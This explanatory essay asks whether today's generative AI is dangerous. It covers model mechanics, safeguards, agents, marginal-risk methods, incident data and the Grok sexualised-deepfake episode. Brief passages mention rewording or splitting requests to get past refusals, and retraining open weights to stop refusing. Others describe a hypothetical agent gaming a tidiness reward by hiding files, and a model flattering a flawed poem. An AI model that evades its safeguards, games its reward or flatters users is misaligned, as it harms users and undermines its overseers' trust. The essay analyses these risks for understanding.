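# Are Today's Generative AI Systems Dangerous, and How Does That Question Differ from Catastrophic-Risk Arguments?

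## What generative AI systems are and what "dangerous" can mean

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Well-known products include the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude and the image maker Midjourney. Each is built on a model, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. A company then builds a product around the model by adding parts such as a chat window, filters, web search and links to other programs. The "system" is the model together with these parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use such general-purpose AI in daily life. People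 publicly disagree about whether it endangers these users, and they often use the word "dangerous" to mean quite different things.

### How a text generator works

A text generator is a large language model. It takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" 40 per cent, "floor" 15 per cent and "theorem" almost nothing (the figures are invented). Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An essay of a thousand words takes more than a thousand such runs. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

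P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given".

The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers feed the model a vast quantity of text and score its prediction at each token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. An algorithm then reduces the penalty slightly by adjusting the model's weights, or parameters, which set the strength of the connections inside it. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reports that large language models can have up to a trillion parameters. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Learning many facts lowers the penalty, because facts help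 to predict text, but the penalty doesn't separately measure whether a statement is true, which is one reason models still state falsehoods fluently.

Pre-training yields a model that continues text, and it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Developers therefore train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people rate its outputs and reward the model for those that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward instead. Human approval is an imperfect measure of how good an answer is. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku. The model praises the poem without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

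### How an image generator works

Alt and colleagues list two main designs for image generators: generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to spot the fakes, and diffusion models, which start from visual noise. To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture in small steps until only noise remains. The program shows the network a picture from one of these steps, and the network estimates the noise in it. The program can score the estimate exactly because it added the noise.

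To generate an image, the software works in the other direction, starting from pure random noise. At each step, the network uses the user's description to estimate which part of the image is noise, and the software removes some of that estimated noise. After many steps, broad shapes and then details emerge. Many products do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end, which saves computing time. The same description gives a different picture if the starting noise is different. The user doesn't need to supply a photograph, though many products also accept one and replace a chosen part of it. Video generators typically add a component that keeps successive images consistent.

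### Safeguards and open weights

A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful output or action. Developers build some safeguards into the model by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. They add others around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts for abuse, and limits on who may have access. Safeguards can be separate from the model's underlying abilities. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), from the technical website TecAdmin, notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, released one underlying model under two names that month. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic supplies it only to organisations it has verified and to some business customers.

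Users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by rewording a refused request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The success rate of such attacks had been falling but was still fairly high when they wrote. Developers respond by layering safeguards, so a filter may still block a request that the model fails to refuse.

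A developer's control over a model depends on who has its weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can quickly tighten a filter or close an account. Others, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of some models, so anyone can download, run and change them. Researchers can then inspect these open-weight models, small firms can adapt them to a neglected language or a specialised trade, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer loses control, because anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests, no company monitors its use on that person's computer, and nobody can recall every copy. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds,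 keeping an ability behind a company's filters does little more than delay unfiltered access to it.

### From text to action

An AI agent is a generative model that runs in a loop with tools. The model still outputs tokens, as it does in a chatbot, but other software uses them differently. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder of 300 downloaded files.

1. The agent program sends the model the request, along with instructions on how to phrase a command for the computer.
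2. The model outputs `ls Downloads`, the command that lists the contents of the folder.
3. The program recognises this line as a command and runs it. The computer returns 300 file names.
4. The program adds the names to the text so far and runs the model again.
5. With names such as `invoice_march.pdf` now in its input, the model outputs a command to create a folder called "Invoices" and another to move the invoices there.
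6. The program runs both. One file fails to move because its name contains a space, which the computer reads as the gap between two separate names, and the error message goes back into the text.
7. The model outputs a corrected command with the file's name in quotation marks. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message for the user, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

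The model here still only produces text, but the rest of the system runs that text as commands. In a chat window, `rm holiday.jpg`, the command to delete a file, has no effect unless a person decides to type it, while in the loop the same characters delete the photograph. Mistakes can also build on one another, since each result becomes input for the next command. Bengio and colleagues regard agents as riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. A user can require approval before every deletion, but people who approve hundreds of commands stop reading them. A user can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an area sealed off from everything else, but then it cannot do some of the jobs its owner wanted done.

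By late November 2026 the leading systems included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November), and Google's Gemini 4 family, which TecAdmin lists as complete from 18 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported the OpenAI release. Shortly before GPT-6.2's release, Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Companies now sell the most capable models as agents as well as chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the models for professional work, coding and "computer use", which means operating programs on a screen. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes always-on agents for consumers, including OpenAI's "dots", which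 work across several of a user's own computers, and Meta's Muse, which books tickets and audits subscriptions.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

A hazard is something able to cause harm, whether or not it has done so. Exposure is the extent to which people, or things they value, lie within its reach. Harm is the injury or loss itself. Risk combines the chance of a harm with how bad it would be. (Writers on employment use "AI exposure" in another sense, for the degree to which AI could affect an occupation.)

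With the file agent, the hazard is software that can delete files. Exposure depends on which folders it can open and whether the owner has a backup. The harm would be losing the photographs. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the agent wrongly deletes something valuable once in every 1,000 runs. Someone who runs it twice a year has little to worry about. But if people run it ten million times a day in total, they lose something valuable about 10,000 times a day. A news report could accurately emphasize either the low risk to that one user or the large number of losses overall.

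*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing such systems, applies similar reasoning to misinformation. A test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the product, in what setting, and whether it clearly labels machine-made content. Any harm to public knowledge also depends on fact-checkers and on how people share news. A laboratory result about a model's abilities is therefore evidence of a hazard, but calling it a risk also requires evidence about these other factors.

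Analysts often measure risk by multiplying probability by severity, which can hide important differences between risks. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of a thousand deaths, but many people would not treat the two alike, and nobody can check a one-in-a-million figure by counting past cases. These problems matter most for the largest harms. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of vital systems such as power or food supply. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover from it.

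Harms also differ by cause, and the file agent can supply an example of each.

- Misuse is harm that a person brings about on purpose. A thief sets the agent to search a stolen laptop for bank statements.
- In an accident the system has the right task and botches it. The agent reads 03/04 as 4 March when the owner meant 3 April, and throws out the wrong records.
- Misalignment means that the system pursues an aim its developers or users did not intend, perhaps very competently. An agent whose training rewarded tidy-looking folders moves everything into a hidden directory.
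- Gradual social damage needs no single failure. Over several years the staff of an office stop learning where their records are, until nobody can check the agent's work.

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, counting both invented facts and loss of control over AI systems as malfunctions. One reason to keep accidents and misalignment separate is that greater skill should make botched tasks rarer, but a more skilful system with the wrong aim may do more damage. Remedies also differ. Identity checks on customers may stop a thief but will not prevent a misread date. Evidence of gradual damage is still early. Bengio and colleagues report signs that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companion apps show patterns of increased loneliness.

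### Three claims in one sentence

"AI is dangerous" can mean that AI harms people now. It can mean that present systems could do grave harm if someone misused them or gave them access to the wrong things. Or it can mean that present systems lead to later ones that could cause a catastrophe. A person can hold any of these views without the others.

These claims also require different evidence. The claim about present harm rests on records such as court cases, incident reports and medical files, along with a rough estimate of how many people used the same product without injury. The claim about grave harm concerns a hazard, so the lack of a recorded disaster does not refute it. The relevant evidence is what the systems can do in tests, how well the safeguards hold and who has access. The claim about later systems also requires a forecast that abilities will keep growing, that developers will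 fail to control what they build, and that the failure will be too large to repair. Someone can accept every recorded harm from chatbots and still reject one of those predictions.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but say the evidence for risks from future abilities consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. In February 2026 they judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working unaided. That judgement cannot settle whether models released later, in November 2026, have the abilities needed to escape control.

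Suppose a school is deciding whether to allow AI tools. A teacher says AI is dangerous because last term a pupil used an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, who then stopped coming to lessons. A parent who writes software replies that the danger is hype, because a program that predicts the next word is not about to take over the world. They could both be right, since the parent is rejecting a forecast the teacher never made and isn't denying that the picture did harm. The parent's argument does have a weakness, which is that "predicts the next word" describes the model and leaves out any tools connected to it. They would get further by naming the system, the harm and the people it could affect, and by asking what the pupil could have done anyway with a photo editor, which is the question of marginal risk.

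## How to compare a system with the tools people already had

The pupil who made a fake picture of a classmate could probably have made one without AI, given enough time and practice. Marginal risk is the additional risk from the image generator. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The paper focuses on models with open weights because a developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them, but the method works for other systems too.

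It has six steps. Take spear-phishing, in which a criminal sends a scam email tailored to one victim.

1. Identify the threat: the misuse, the people who would carry it out and their resources. Here, criminals with little technical skill get a model to write the emails.
2. Establish the existing risk. How many such emails did criminals send before they had the model, and how much did victims lose?
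3. List the existing defences. Spam filters, warnings in email programs and laws against fraud already stop some attempts.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Do the model's emails get past the filters more often than a criminal's own, or fool more people?
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. Email companies might retrain their filters, perhaps with help from the same kind of model.
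6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption might be that writing the email was the hard part, when finding victims or moving the money could be harder.

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it on every step. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. At the fourth step, four studies offered no evidence of added risk and two offered some. Hazell (2023) described the spear-phishing threat clearly but did not examine whether a model's emails get past the protections in email services. Musser (2023) showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the costs of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which are probably higher than the cost of writing. Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked whether untrained people could use a model to obtain a pandemic virus, but did not compare the model's help with what is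 already on the internet.

Only Thiel and colleagues (2023), who studied computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered all six steps. As a starting point, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They also explained what would happen if such images surged, including the extra work for investigators trying to find real children among the fakes.

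Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study can still be right. Without a comparison to existing tools, the added risk is unknown, and anyone who claims it is small needs evidence too. Some of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. That is a reason to check their scoring, and they explain every score in an appendix.

They also applied the steps themselves to two cases. They judged that open models add little risk in automated searches for software security flaws, because attackers already had free programs for this, defenders could use them too, and the team knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo editors had existed for years, but a model adapted to one person's face lets people with no skill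 make such images, and there were already victims.

The verdict on security flaws dates from February 2024. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the newest tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Anyone assessing the agents of late 2026 has to check both again.

The six steps do not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside scenarios in which AI takes control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a similar procedure: first estimating the risk without language models, then estimating how much they add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline because there is no earlier record of people losing control of AI.

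### Putting numbers on the difference

A simple sum shows what an assessor needs to find out:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The assessor calculates this with and without the system, and the difference is the marginal risk. For accidents, "attempts" means the number of times people use the system, and "success" means a failure that hurts someone. All the figures in this table are invented.

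| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refund claims, without AI | 10,000 | 5% | £40 | £20,000 |
| False refund claims, with AI | 1,000,000 | 4% | £40 | £1,600,000 |
| Mass-casualty attack, without AI | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 deaths | 10 deaths |
| Mass-casualty attack, with AI | 10 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 deaths | 30 deaths |

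In the first case, people send shops made-up complaints to get refunds. AI lets them write the letters with almost no effort, so shops receive a hundred times as many. Shops grow suspicious and each letter becomes a little less likely to work, but the total loss still rises eightyfold. A researcher who showed shop managers one letter written by a person and one written by AI would find the AI letter no more convincing, and would miss the increase in losses.

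In the second case, the number of attempts stays the same and each attempt's chance of success rises by two in a million. Because a success would kill a million people, that adds 20 expected deaths a year. The chance of at least one successful attack in a given year rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000. The historical record would almost certainly not reveal this change, since we should expect it to show no successful attacks with or without AI.

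The second sum is also much less reliable, because an assessor cannot check its probabilities against past cases. If the true rise in probability were a tenth as large, the sum would be 2 added expected deaths instead of 20. The assessor should therefore give a range for it and explain where the probabilities came from.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

People can draw very different conclusions from the same results by choosing a convenient baseline. Suppose that 5 per cent of beginners complete a difficult laboratory task with no help, 30 per cent with web search, and 36 per cent with web search and a chatbot, while 90 per cent of specialists succeed (these figures are also invented). A worried campaigner can truthfully say that beginners with a chatbot succeed about seven times as often as beginners with no help. The developer can truthfully say that the chatbot adds six percentage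 points over web search, or that beginners who use it do far worse than specialists. Since most beginners already have the internet, the six-point difference is the closest measure of what the chatbot adds for them.

Baselines vary just as much in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers have compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours standard tools such as internet search as the baseline.

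Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a steady rise in risk. If ten successive releases each increase a risk by 5 per cent, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by about 63 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, citing Alaga and Chen (2025). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of a slippery slope and rejects comparing a new model with all other available models, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards.

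But a developer can reasonably reply that holding back a model prevents little if thousands of people already have an equally capable one. That argument applies to a single release. To estimate how much risk all releases together have added, an assessor needs a fixed starting point, such as what people could do in 2021.

Leaving out defensive uses makes a system look more dangerous than it is. Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers using language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a tool that finds software faults by feeding programs unexpected inputs. Google has used such models to explain what malicious software does. Attackers are less likely to succeed if defenders repair flaws sooner, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the repair. Defensive uses also don't offset every harm. Kapoor and colleagues found few promising defences against fake sexual images.

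### What incident counts can show

An incident database collects reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It can prove that a kind of harm happens and often show how, but it cannot measure how common the harm is.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled their disagreements. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, the harm, who it affected and what had gone wrong.

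Use-related problems appeared as causes 301 times in the sample, compared with 118 for faults in development or testing and 112 for faults in design. One incident could have several causes. Malicious use alone appeared 198 times, while models stating falsehoods as fact appeared 56 times. Most incidents hurt people who had not used the system themselves, such as the subject of a fake video. Asking only whether a chatbot is safe for its users would therefore miss most of these incidents.

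Velázquez and colleagues had studied 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found the opposite, that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. It might also partly reflect method, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in their sample. Journalists are more likely to report a sensational deepfake than an employee passing off a chatbot's work as their own. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst plausible case. They did this when a chatbot had persuaded a user to have their dog put down, although the decision might have been right.

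Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations until many of its decisions share the same bias. Adding up small failures would not reveal this harm, because it comes partly from how earlier decisions affect later ones.

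Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. These totals cover all kinds of AI. Human editors add cases to the database slowly, mostly from English-language media, and they are still adding older cases, so past totals change. A separate monitor from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, searches the news automatically in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Much of that gap must come from the way the two projects collect cases.

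Neither total shows the risk per use. Suppose people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024. A 55 per cent rise in incidents would then mean about 22 per cent fewer incidents per use, even though more people came to harm. Surveys offer a partial check. In one by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey had no respondents from China.

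### What an analogy can prove

People also make comparisons without numbers. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, autocomplete, a tool, a weapon and a pollutant. Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or its side effects. He argues that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a particular purpose.

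The choice of comparison can still matter a great deal. People suing the makers of image generators have described the systems as collage tools that contain compressed copies of the training images. Others compare the software to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, because the models do not store compressed copies. The collage comparison suggests copyright infringement, while the inspector comparison suggests lawful use. A judge has to look at how the software works to choose between them.

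An analogy supports a prediction only if the two things share the feature that produces the result. Publishing a software security flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair it, and some people argue on this basis that researchers should publish powerful AI models openly. Maas points out that AI may exploit social weaknesses, which can be much harder to "patch". A software company can send out a repair overnight, but nobody can change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice that quickly. The analogy therefore doesn't show that publishing AI models would help defenders.

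A good analogy can show that a supposedly new harm has happened before, or suggest a remedy worth testing, but not how often the harm will happen this time. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) objects to articles claiming that "AI is nothing new because it is just like X", partly because people don't understand AI well enough to make confident predictions from such comparisons. The same objection applies to analogies that make AI sound terrifying.

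Four checks help test a comparison: who acts, what skill and money they need, how the harm scales, and whether anyone can trace or undo it. The table applies these checks to the claim that AI is just another search engine.

| Check | Search engine | Chatbot on a company's servers | Agent with open weights on a user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The user | The user, with the model's advice | The agent, sometimes without approval for each step |
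| What skill and cost? | The user finds, judges and combines the pages | The model combines and explains them, sometimes wrongly | The user needs a capable computer and some technical skill to set it up |
| How does the harm scale? | With the user's time | With the user's time, though text is almost free | With the computing power available |
| Can anyone trace or undo it? | The company may have records | The company may have records and can close the account | The developer cannot see the use or withdraw the model |

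The comparison works reasonably well for the chatbot, except that the chatbot requires less skill from the user, but it works badly for the agent. Being able to trace a harm also doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo it. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but the police can identify the person who posted a private picture and still be unable to remove every copy. Comparisons with photo editors, cars, drones or nuclear weapons need the same checks, and they may hold for one kind of AI system but not another.

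### Five questions for any particular harm

1. How bad is the worst plausible outcome? A plausible outcome needs a sequence of steps that someone can describe and check.
2. How much harm is on record, and among how many users?
3. What does the system add to what people could already do? The answer should name the baseline and include any help the system gives to defenders.
4. At what level of ability or access does the answer change? A model might add little risk behind a company's filters and much more once anyone can download it or connect it to tools.
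5. How good is the evidence? An experiment comparing people with and without the system is better evidence of what it adds than a demonstration with no comparison group, but even a good experiment may not reflect what criminals do outside the laboratory.

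## Fake images, and the comparison with photo editing

People often answer worries about AI-made pictures by pointing out that society coped with the photo editor Photoshop, which came out in 1990. Much of that answer is right, but it is far more convincing for a doctored news photograph than for a fake nude of a schoolgirl.

### The case that nothing much has changed

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, video or recording of something that never happened, usually showing a real person. Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compared deepfakes with older photo manipulation in Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* in 2019. Stalin's regime erased his enemies from photographs without computers. When digital editing arrived, Newsweek warned in "When Photographs Lie" that governments with something to hide would no longer have to worry about photographers. FIRE's *Deepfakes,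 democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, a 2024 explainer from an American free-speech group, gives much earlier examples of the same alarm. A critic complained in 1858 that the telegraph was too fast for the truth, and by 1897 the New-York Tribune was telling its readers to stop believing that photographs do not lie.

Westling also explains why the crisis that Newsweek predicted never came. In June 1994 Time magazine darkened O.J. Simpson's police photograph for its cover while Newsweek printed the original, so shoppers saw the two side by side. Scandals over retouched fashion models taught more people what editors could do. Readers began to judge a picture partly by who had published it, and publishers had reputations to protect. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times quickly fired a journalist who had altered photographs of the Iraq War. Westling argues that this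 happened without major legislation, and he expects clumsy deepfakes to educate the public in the same way. He concedes that there may be more fakes now that anyone with a smartphone can make one, and that the internet spreads them much faster than anything could in the 1990s.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics of the argument think those concessions undermine most of it. *You're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop*, Weatherbed's 2024 article for The Verge, compares two ways of maliciously editing a photograph to make it look as if somebody has a drug problem. Someone using Photoshop needs a computer and a subscription costing $263.88 a year, although free editors exist. They have to find pictures of drug equipment with the right lighting and angle, cut them out, blend them in and add shadows. On a Google Pixel 9 phone, one of Weatherbed's colleagues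 tapped part of a photograph and typed a description of a syringe and some lines of crumbled chalk. The software matched the angle, the light and even the texture of the rug.

PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* uses a thought experiment to make the point about volume. A hundred unskilled people with an image generator could produce a great many pictures in a minute, while a hundred talented digital artists working from scratch would finish almost nothing. Both articles show that faking images has become easier, but neither counts the fakes in circulation, so they don't show how much more of it people do.

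AI image generation and photo editing are alike on some of the four checks on analogies and differ on others. In both cases a person decides to make the fake, so the tools are similar in who acts, unless the AI product also publishes the picture. Making a fake now takes almost no skill and costs less. Output used to grow with the hours an editor put in, and now it grows with the computing power a company makes available. Little has changed for the victim in tracing and undoing the fake, since copies of a picture spread the same way whatever software made it. But a company that runs a generator on its own servers may have records of who asked for what, which a maker of desktop software would not. Photoshop now includes an AI generator, so the comparison only makes sense if "Photoshop" means editing by hand.

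The argument from adaptation explains how people become harder to fool, but some pictures do harm without fooling anyone. Weatherbed cites a study in which media images lowered women's and girls' opinion of their own bodies by the same amount whether or not the images were labeled as altered. FIRE gives an example from Peter Carlyon of the think tank RAND, a crude but hugely popular fake image of football fans waving a giant Palestinian flag. People shared it as part of a story they liked, and whether it was real hardly mattered. FIRE uses the example to suggest that critics worry too much about deception. But if people enjoy and share pictures they know to be fake, public awareness will not do much for someone humiliated by such a picture.

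### Sexual images made without consent

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who made fake pornographic videos of celebrities. Westling cites him, and the ban Reddit then imposed, as a sign that public outrage was raising awareness. Early face-swapping software worked best with many pictures of the target and required some technical skill, so famous women were the obvious victims. "Nudifying" services removed both obstacles. They can produce a fake nude from a single ordinary photograph of a clothed person, such as a school or holiday picture, so almost anyone could become the victim of a classmate, a colleague or a former partner. Kapoor and colleagues, who devised the six-step test for marginal risk, were considering this kind of image when they judged the added risk considerable.

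Most of the victims are women and girls. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) cite a report that 96 per cent of deepfakes posted online show women in pornography made without their consent. They describe adolescents as particularly vulnerable and say that victims have suffered lasting anxiety and distress, and in some cases suicidal tendencies. Their claim that the number of pornographic deepfake videos rose by 464 per cent needs more caution, because they measure the rise from 2019 in the abstract but from 2022 to 2023 in the introduction, which would imply very different rates of growth.

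The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, reported in 2024 that 15 per cent of the high-school students it surveyed knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The share who were victims may be much lower, because a thousand pupils can know of the same picture. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, reported in 2025 that about one in eight of the Americans aged 13 to 20 it surveyed knew a victim, and about one in 17 said that someone had made such an image of them. The results depend on who agrees to take part and what they are willing to admit, and a victim may never learn that a picture exists. Both surveys were conducted before the largest known episode.

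### Grok, winter 2025–26

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has its own account on Musk's social network, X. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people. They could ask Grok in a few words to remove a woman's clothes, put her in a bikini or pose her sexually, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. Users could therefore create and publish these images on X without having to find a nudifying website and then share the picture themselves.

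Three groups tried to measure what followed. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reviewed what Grok had posted over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample from 11 days of public posts and sorted it with AI's help, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). AI Forensics, a research group, collected posts that mentioned Grok, and Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) gives its results.

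| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images posted in nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 images sampled from about 4.6 million | 65% were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire"; of these, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger |

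The first two totals are closer than they look, because CCDH also counted men and children. Its figure for women alone was just under two million, close to the newspaper's. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to the full set. With a sample that large, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and software that guesses ages from pictures will add further errors.

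The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling. CCDH's examples include a child's "before-school selfie" that Grok turned into a picture of her in a bikini, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The category therefore includes images that aren't nude, and some that are legal in many countries. The totals also don't show how many different people appeared in the pictures or how many had agreed to it. But the counts may understate what Grok generated, because they cover only what it posted publicly.

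Even so, three million pictures in 11 days is about 190 a minute. Someone who needed ten minutes to make each picture in a photo editor would have to work for 57 years without a break, so hand editing would have produced almost none of them. The addition is smaller when compared with the nudifying sites that already existed in 2025, because some of these users would have gone to one of those sites instead, though none of the three estimates can show how many.

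X first put the responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January statement warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying customers, which may have reduced the number of images, but those customers could still make them. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on undressing people. Engadget reports that a day later, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and anyone with the direct address of an image from a deleted post could still open it.

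Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risk before changing its service and how quickly X removes illegal pictures (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom was still issuing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

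The European Union has been no quicker. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported that in January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. One of them had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Lawsuits accuse xAI of training Grok on child abuse material and of leaving out safeguards that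 are standard in the industry. A court would have to test these allegations, but they suggest that asking why Grok refused so little is more useful in this case than asking whether AI is like Photoshop.

### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. It found 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These are photorealistic still images that IWF analysts judged to meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The count excludes videos, which have also increased sharply. Most of the images showed girls, and most showed children aged seven to 13.

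The IWF applied much stricter criteria to reach its 6,310 than CCDH did to reach its 23,000 for Grok, so the gap doesn't show that the IWF missed most of the problem. Vergnolle calls the Grok pictures child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's own category was sexualised images of people who were probably children, and software did much of the sorting. The IWF's figure is also limited by what its analysts come across, so it would rise if they searched harder or found one large collection. Two periods are too few to establish a trend.

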